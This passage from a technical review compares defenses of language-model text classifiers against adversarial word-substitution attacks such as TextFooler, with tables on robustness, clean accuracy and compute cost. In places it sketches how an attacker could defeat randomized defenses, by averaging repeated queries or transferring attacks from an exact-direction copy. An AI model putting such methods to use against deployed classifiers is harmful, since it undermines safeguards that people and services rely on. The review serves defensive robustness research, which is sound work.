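Suppose a text has three tokens with vectors (4, 1), (4, −1) and (5, 0). The dominant direction is (1, 0), and removing it leaves (0, 1), (0, −1) and (0, 0), which are only the differences between the tokens. PuRe then combines the vectors with a form of attention with no trainable parameters and averages them into one vector for the classifier. The model trains as usual with these steps in place.

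Wang and colleagues suggest that the dominant direction mostly reflects very common words and gives attackers a predictable target. Removing it spreads the vectors more evenly, and they expect this to make the boundary between classes more stable. They acknowledge that this direction might carry information the classifier needs on some tasks.

They tested PuRe on eight datasets with TextAttack's default settings. The table shows BERT's accuracy on SST-2 in per cent.

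| Defense | Clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1 | 6.3 | 30.4 | 13.8 |
| FreeLB | 92.2 | 10.8 | 36.6 | 20.9 |
| DNE | 86.7 | 10.9 | 24.1 | 19.7 |
| SAFER | 91.8 | 7.6 | 32.6 | 14.1 |
| Adversarial label smoothing | 91.3 | 18.1 | 42.4 | 22.2 |
| AdvFooler | 90.6 | 11.6 | 39.1 | 17.4 |
| PuRe | 90.9 | 30.4 | 47.2 | 36.0 |

PuRe had the highest accuracy under attack in 15 of 18 combinations of attack and dataset, excluding the multiple-choice tests. Wang and colleagues did not compare it with high-temperature training, although the 2025 benchmark had reported a higher score for that method under TextFooler. The test may also have underestimated SAFER by omitting its vote over many altered copies, since SAFER's reported running time is the same as an undefended model's.

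Removing the dominant direction does not by itself explain PuRe's results. On SST-2, accuracy under TextFooler was 10.3% with only this removal, 16.1% with only the attention step, and 30.4% with both.

Some of PuRe's robustness also depends on randomness. To save time, PuRe uses a randomized method to estimate the dominant direction. When Wang and colleagues calculated the direction exactly, accuracy under TextFooler fell from 30.4% to 24.5% on SST-2 and from 17.2% to 3.9% on MRPC, barely above the undefended model's 2.3%. They suggest that randomness makes the model harder to attack by making its output less predictable. Randomness may also have improved training, since clean accuracy on MRPC was 82.2% with the randomized method and 75.8% with the exact one.

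Wang and colleagues report no adaptive attack on PuRe. An attacker could average the scores over repeated queries, or craft adversarial texts against a copy of the model that computes the direction exactly and then submit them to the randomized version. Calibrating the scores would also show whether PuRe changes the model's confidence enough to disrupt the search.

PuRe was less effective with a generative model. On Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters, it raised accuracy under TextFooler from 5.7% to 9.1% but made almost no difference under TextBugger or PWWS. Removing the three leading directions instead of one raised accuracy under TextFooler to 13.2%. Wang and colleagues think larger generative models spread the relevant information over more directions, but they tested no model with more than a billion parameters.

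### A 2026 hybrid that refuses to answer

*Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* applies a version of PuRe to the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 and combines it with two methods that can refuse a question. One refuses when the first predicted token is too uncertain, and the other trains the model to judge whether it is sure of its answer. A small network selects which of the three methods to follow, using 31 features of the input and the methods' outputs.

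The researchers attacked the system with simplified versions of TextFooler, TextBugger and PWWS, and with typing errors. Their main accuracy figures under attack range from 79.9% to 94.1%, but count only the questions the system answered. The table adds the share of all attacked questions that it answered correctly, calculated from the published figures. All figures are percentages. FEVER tests whether the system can judge if evidence supports a claim, and HotpotQA requires it to combine several facts.

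| Dataset | Clean questions refused | Attacked questions refused | Accuracy when answering under attack | Attacked questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 14.1 | 81.1 | 89.4 | 16.9 |
| HotpotQA | 22.2 | 90.0 | 79.9 | 8.0 |
| CSQA | 0.1 | 86.5 | 87.2 | 11.8 |
| SIQA | 0.3 | 96.8 | 94.1 | 3.0 |

The system therefore works mainly as a detector. On SIQA it refused nearly all attacked questions and almost no clean ones. That would be an excellent result if it held against an informed attacker. On HotpotQA it also refused more than a fifth of the clean questions.

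The version of PuRe used alone answered every question and scored between 70.5% and 76.3% under attack, compared with 24.5% to 51.0% for undefended Llama. Much of this difference may not reflect robustness. On clean FEVER questions, the same version scored 81.7% and the undefended model 51.8%, a much larger gap than a defense would normally produce. The undefended model also scored higher on attacked HotpotQA questions than on clean ones (51.0% and 44.0%), which shouldn't happen if the attack is only meant to turn correct answers into wrong ones.

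The researchers leave adaptive attacks on the whole system to future work, noting that an attacker might target the network that chooses between methods. The same gap exists for text defenses that add noise or masks to an input and then use a model to restore it, such as MaskPure and DiffuseDef. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey of this approach, found no published adaptive attack on either. For images, researchers have built attacks that compute gradients through the restoration process.

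## What robustness costs in clean accuracy and computation

Most texts that a deployed classifier receives are probably ordinary. If a defense makes the classifier less accurate or much slower on these texts, it has that drawback whether or not anyone attacks.

### Clean accuracy by family

The table shows how much each defense changed BERT's clean accuracy, in percentage points. The first two columns of figures come from Li and colleagues' 2021 comparison, and the other two come from Hoang and colleagues, who tested several of the same defenses alongside AdvFooler.

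| Defense | AG News, 2021 | IMDB, 2021 | AG News, Hoang | IMDB, Hoang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreeLB++ | +0.6 | +1.1 | – | – |
| FreeLB | +0.2 | +0.9 | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| PGD | +0.2 | +1.1 | – | – |
| InfoBERT | +0.6 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| Data augmentation | −0.1 | −0.2 | – | – |
| SAFER | −0.2 | −0.6 | −0.7 | 0.0 |
| DNE | −0.6 | −1.7 | – | – |
| ASCC | −2.2 | −4.3 | −5.1 | −3.7 |
| RanMASK | −2.8 | +0.2 | −5.0 | +0.5 |
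| AdvFooler | – | – | −1.5 | −0.2 |

Embedding-space training barely reduced clean accuracy and sometimes improved it. ASCC reduced it substantially on both datasets, and RanMASK only on AG News. Because the test sets are large, the choice of texts could explain only differences of up to about 0.7 points on AG News and 0.5 on IMDB. FreeLB++'s gain exceeds that range on IMDB but not on AG News.

BERT makes few errors to begin with, so a loss of two or three points in clean accuracy is a large relative increase in errors. RanMASK raised the number of misclassified news items from 55 to 83 per thousand, an increase of about half. ASCC also increased errors on IMDB by about half.

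The AdvFooler paper reports smaller accuracy losses for BERT on AG News than the table does. Its figure for AdvFooler is 0.53 points, apparently because it subtracts AdvFooler's accuracy on the full test set from 94.2%, undefended BERT's accuracy on the 1,000 attacked texts. Undefended BERT scored 95.14% on the full test set, so the loss was 1.47 points, more than the one-point limit Hoang and colleagues set when they chose the amount of noise.

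In *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite*, Gupta, Blum and colleagues (2023) found larger losses in clean accuracy for methods that randomize the input. Their defense, ATINTER, is a T5 language model trained to turn adversarial texts back into the originals and to copy clean texts unchanged. Sample Shielding, another method in the table, classifies random samples of a text's words and combines the answers. The figures are BERT's clean accuracy in per cent.

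| Defense | SST-2 | MR | MNLI | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.4 | 84.2 | 83.5 | 94.9 |
| SAFER | 89.3 | 85.5 | 78.0 | 91.2 |
| Sample Shielding | 76.8 | 76.2 | 41.4 | 90.8 |
| ATINTER | 92.0 | 84.3 | 83.0 | 94.7 |

SAFER lost 3.7 points of clean accuracy on AG News in Gupta and colleagues' tests, but only 0.2 in the 2021 comparison. Gupta and colleagues describe SAFER as leaving the classifier unchanged, but the original method trains it on randomly altered texts. If they skipped that training, that would explain much of the difference.

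Sample Shielding's clean accuracy on MNLI is not far above the 33% expected from guessing among three labels. It still appears to be the most robust method on that dataset because Gupta and colleagues define adversarial accuracy as 100% minus the attack success rate. Under TextFooler, this measure is 17.5% for Sample Shielding and 16.1% for ATINTER. Multiplying it by clean accuracy gives the share of all texts that each method still classified correctly under attack, which is 7.2% for Sample Shielding and 13.4% for ATINTER.

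### Small shifts and missing words

Embedding-space training can improve clean accuracy because it acts as a regularizer, which is anything that keeps a model from fitting accidents of its training data. For a small norm limit ε, the worst loss near a text is approximately

L(X) + ε‖g‖

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embeddings. Training therefore lowers the ordinary loss and also penalises steep changes around each text. This discourages the model from relying on the exact values of the embeddings, but the model still receives every word when it classifies a new text.

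The approximation fails for large shifts, which may be why clean accuracy fell when Li and colleagues used more than five ascent steps. Not every model benefits, either. In Wang and Lin's 2025 benchmark, PGD lowered DeBERTa's clean accuracy by 0.1 to 1.5 points on all four datasets that aren't multiple-choice.

RanMASK, in contrast, hides words in every copy it classifies. At a masking rate of 90%, each copy of an average AG News item shows about four of its 44 words. On IMDB, Zeng and colleagues masked only 30% of the words, which leaves about 146 in an average review. The 2021 comparison used the settings from the original papers, so this difference probably explains why RanMASK lost accuracy only on AG News.

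Zeng and colleagues suggest that masking even helps on IMDB because it stops the model from relying on irrelevant words. They report a gain of 1.5 points for RoBERTa, but every accuracy in their IMDB table ends in .0 or .5, which suggests they tested on only 200 reviews. The gain would then amount to three more reviews classified correctly. The results of Hoang and colleagues are more convincing because they used the full test set, with gains of 0.5 points for BERT and 1.1 for RoBERTa.

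Masking does more harm when the label depends on a few words. Zeng and colleagues consider a text whose only positive word is "love" and argue that RanMASK should usually classify it correctly if the masking rate is below 50%. The outcome also depends on how the model labels the masked copies without "love". At a masking rate of 60%, 40% of the copies keep the word. If the model labels all the others negative, the wrong label wins the vote 60 to 40. If it splits them evenly, the correct label still wins 70 to 30.

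Using a language model to replace masked words before classification can reduce the loss of clean accuracy that masking causes. *MaskPure* reports clean accuracies between 95.6% and 96.3% on AG News when 30% of the words are masked and refilled in each of 11 copies of a text, compared with 95.9% for undefended BERT. Clean accuracy fell at higher masking rates because the language model had fewer visible words from which to predict the missing ones.

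Training over synonym neighbourhoods also removes information, by teaching the model to ignore differences between listed words, some of which it may need. Preparing the model better for the attack can lower clean accuracy further. When Li and colleagues gave the defenders the attacker's synonym list, clean accuracy on AG News fell by another 0.5 points for SAFER and DNE and 0.9 for ASCC.

### SAFER's neighbourhood size

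*SAFER* varies K, the largest number of words that can replace a given word in the random copies. The table shows its results for a convolutional network on IMDB, in per cent.

| K | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.5 | 65.6 | 22.9 |
| 50 | 88.5 | 77.3 | 11.2 |
| 100 | 88.1 | 81.2 | 6.9 |
| 250 | 84.8 | 80.0 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 67.5 | 65.1 | 2.4 |

With K at 20, two synonyms often have noticeably different sets of replacements, so the proof fails for many reviews that the model classifies correctly. A larger K makes the sets overlap more, so the proof succeeds more often. Increasing K from 20 to 100 raised certified accuracy by 15.6 points and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.4 points, a drop that could be due to chance with 1,250 reviews.

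Beyond 100, the sets include increasingly dissimilar words, and the model makes more errors on the copies. Certified accuracy then falls too, because it cannot exceed clean accuracy. At 1,000, the model misclassifies almost a third of the reviews, though it is certifiably robust on nearly all those it classifies correctly.

### RanMASK's masking rate

Zeng and colleagues varied the masking rate for RoBERTa. In this table, "changes" means the largest number of arbitrary word changes that RanMASK certifies for at least half the texts. These numbers may be somewhat too high, for the reasons given in the section on certificates.

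| Words hidden | AG News accuracy | AG News changes | SST-2 accuracy | SST-2 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2 | 1 | 91.2 | 1 |
| 50% | 95.7 | 1 | 89.3 | 1 |
| 60% | 95.7 | 2 | 84.3 | 1 |
| 70% | 94.5 | 2 | 83.3 | 2 |
| 80% | 92.0 | 3 | 81.4 | 2 |
| 90% | 91.1 | 5 | 49.6 | None |
| 95% | 85.8 | 5 | – | – |

On AG News, raising the rate from 40% to 90% added four certified changes and lowered accuracy by 5.1 points, or about 1.3 points per change. On SST-2, adding one certified change lowered accuracy by 7.9 points, probably because film reviews contain fewer words that indicate the label.

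Raising the masking rate from 90% to 95% on AG News lowered clean accuracy by another 5.3 points and did not raise the median certificate. If an attacker changes five words of a 44-word item, at least one changed word is visible in 39% of the copies when four words are left unmasked, and in 22% when two are. The higher rate exposes fewer copies to the attack, but this gain is roughly canceled because a model given only two words also produces fewer correct votes.

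A low masking rate can make a classifier less robust than no defense. Hoang and colleagues retrained RanMASK on AG News with 30% of the words masked, to bring its clean accuracy close to AdvFooler's. BERT's clean accuracy rose from 90.1% to 93.5%, but its accuracy under TextFooler fell from 54.6% to 24.1%, below undefended BERT's 36.8%. RoBERTa also scored lower than its undefended version under all three attacks.

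### Whether the trade-off is unavoidable

In Zeng and colleagues' table, PGD raised RoBERTa's clean accuracy on AG News from 93.9% to 95.0% and its accuracy under TextFooler from 15.8% to 22.3%. This result is an exception to the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness, which they call well known and say they observed with every model they considered.

A simple argument shows when some loss is unavoidable. Suppose a share s of all texts belongs to pairs in which permitted substitutions turn one text into the other, but the correct labels differ. A fully robust model must give both texts the same label, so it gets one of them wrong. If the two texts in each pair are equally common, then

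clean accuracy ≤ 1 − s/2

For example, if s is 10%, a fully robust model can be at most 95% accurate. Longer synonym lists increase s. So does trying to resist every possible replacement, as RanMASK does, because "hate" could then replace "love".

If the list contains only true synonyms, s is zero and a perfect classifier would be both accurate and robust, but training may not produce one. Gupta and colleagues connect the trade-off in their results with a 2020 analysis of linear regression by Aditi Raghunathan and colleagues. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that adding correctly labeled altered examples to limited training data can increase the error on ordinary examples, even when one predictor fits both kinds perfectly. They also prove that additional unlabeled data can remove this increase. The proofs don't cover networks such as BERT, but they give a reason to suspect that some of the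 lost accuracy comes from too little data rather than from robustness itself.

### When a defense pays

Whether a loss of clean accuracy is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. If attackers alter a share p of all inputs, expected accuracy is

(1 − p) × clean accuracy + p × accuracy under attack

Let c be the clean accuracy that a defense loses and g the accuracy under attack that it gains, both relative to the undefended model. The defense breaks even when (1 − p)c = pg, which gives

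p = c / (c + g)

The table applies this formula to the 2021 results under TextFooler. FreeLB++ on both datasets and RanMASK on IMDB did not lose clean accuracy, so by this measure they are worth using at any attack rate.

| Defense and dataset | Clean accuracy lost | Accuracy under attack gained | Break-even share of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER, AG News | 0.2 | 12.7 | 2% |
| SAFER, IMDB | 0.6 | 29.2 | 2% |
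| DNE, AG News | 0.6 | 9.6 | 6% |
| DNE, IMDB | 1.7 | 17.7 | 9% |
| RanMASK, AG News | 2.8 | 18.8 | 13% |
| ASCC, AG News | 2.2 | 9.1 | 19% |
| ASCC, IMDB | 4.3 | 9.1 | 32% |

If attackers alter 5% of news items, RanMASK's expected accuracy is 89.0%, compared with 90.7% for undefended BERT. If they alter 20%, RanMASK's expected accuracy is higher, at 80.9% compared with 79.4%. On MNLI, attackers would need to alter about 87% of inputs before Sample Shielding had higher expected accuracy than an undefended model.

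These break-even shares assume, among other things, that the attacker runs the full TextFooler search within the 2021 limits and does not adapt it. If an adapted attack halves a defense's gain, a small break-even share nearly doubles. If the gain disappears, there is no break-even share. This happened with SAFER in the test where TextFooler used its own synonyms, which left the defended model slightly less accurate than undefended BERT.

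The formula also gives every error equal weight. If an error caused by an attacker does w times as much harm as an ordinary one, the break-even share becomes c / (c + wg). For RanMASK on AG News, a w of 10 lowers the break-even share from 13% to 1.5%.

Finally, the formula assumes that p stays the same after the defense is deployed, but if attacks become harder, attackers might give up or make more attempts. Average accuracy is also a poor measure if one success is enough for the attacker. TextFooler succeeded on 46% of the AG News texts it attempted against FreeLB++, so an attacker with five such texts would get at least one past the model about 95% of the time, if the outcomes were independent.

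### Training time

Wang and Lin measured how long RoBERTa took to train with each defense, relative to ordinary training. The table's last column gives the average change in clean accuracy, in percentage points, across their four models and the four datasets that aren't multiple-choice.

| Defense | SST-2 | MRPC | SIQA | Average change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 6.3× | 10.2× | 4.1× | −0.1 |
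| FreeLB | 2.6× | 3.1× | 2.2× | +0.4 |
| TA-VAT | 4.2× | 3.9× | 2.6× | +0.6 |
| Flooding-X | 1.2× | 1.3× | 1.1× | −0.3 |
| Label smoothing | 1.1× | 1.1× | 1.1× | +0.1 |
| High-temperature training | 1.1× | 1.1× | 1.0× | −0.1 |

PGD and FreeLB both used five ascent steps. Based on the number of passes through the network, PGD should take about six times as long as ordinary training and FreeLB about five times as long. Some measured times were longer than these estimates and others shorter, so they probably also reflect details of the software.

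Training FreeLB++ with the 30 steps it used on AG News would take roughly 16 to 30 times as long as ordinary training. The lower estimate scales FreeLB's measured time on SST-2 in proportion to the number of steps, and the higher one assumes that each step takes as long as an ordinary training pass.

### Time per prediction

Training happens only once, and a model trained with FreeLB runs as fast as an undefended one. Randomized smoothing adds computation to every prediction. Hoang and colleagues timed BERT on the 25,000 IMDB test reviews.

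| Defense | Total time (seconds) | Time per review (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 3.0 |
| FreeLB | 75 | 3.0 |
| AdvFooler | 77 | 3.1 |
| ASCC | 90 | 3.6 |
| RanMASK | 1,752 | 70 |
| SAFER | 1,772 | 71 |

The smoothing methods took more than 23 times as long as undefended BERT. The 2021 comparison used 16 copies per prediction on IMDB and 100 on AG News. If this test also used 16, classifying the copies would take about 16 times as long as undefended BERT, and making them and combining the results must account for the rest.

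Certifying a prediction takes even more computation. Zeng and colleagues used 1,000 copies of each text to predict its label and another 5,000 to certify the prediction. At three milliseconds per copy, this takes 18 seconds per review, or about five days for the whole IMDB test set.

A busy service would soon use more computation for smoothing than for long adversarial training. If ordinary training goes through the 120,000 AG News training texts three times, and a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, FreeLB++ would add the equivalent of 16 to 31 million forward passes. Smoothing with 100 copies adds 99 forward passes per prediction, so it would add more computation than FreeLB++ after about 160,000 to 320,000 news items.

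Using fewer copies saves time, but it can make a defense look more robust than it is. Moon and colleagues found that a model trained on randomly masked texts resisted attacks best when it classified a single masked copy, and became more vulnerable as they added copies. They conclude that its robustness came largely from obscuring the information the attack needed. Gupta and colleagues reduced SAFER's copies from 100 to 30 because running 100 was impractical, and it was still the slowest defense they timed. ATINTER took 95 milliseconds per text, compared with 22 for SHIELD, which replaces BERT's last layer with a randomized group of classifiers.

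ATINTER can use extra computation to improve robustness without losing clean accuracy. Gupta and colleagues trained rewriters of four sizes to protect BERT on SST-2. Increasing the rewriter's size from 60 million parameters to 3 billion raised the average score under five attacks from 21.9% to 45.9%, while clean accuracy stayed between 92.0% and 92.4%. The largest rewriter has more than 27 times as many parameters as the classifier it protects. Its training examples came from TextFooler, one of the five attacks, and Gupta and colleagues did not test an attack aimed at the rewriter.
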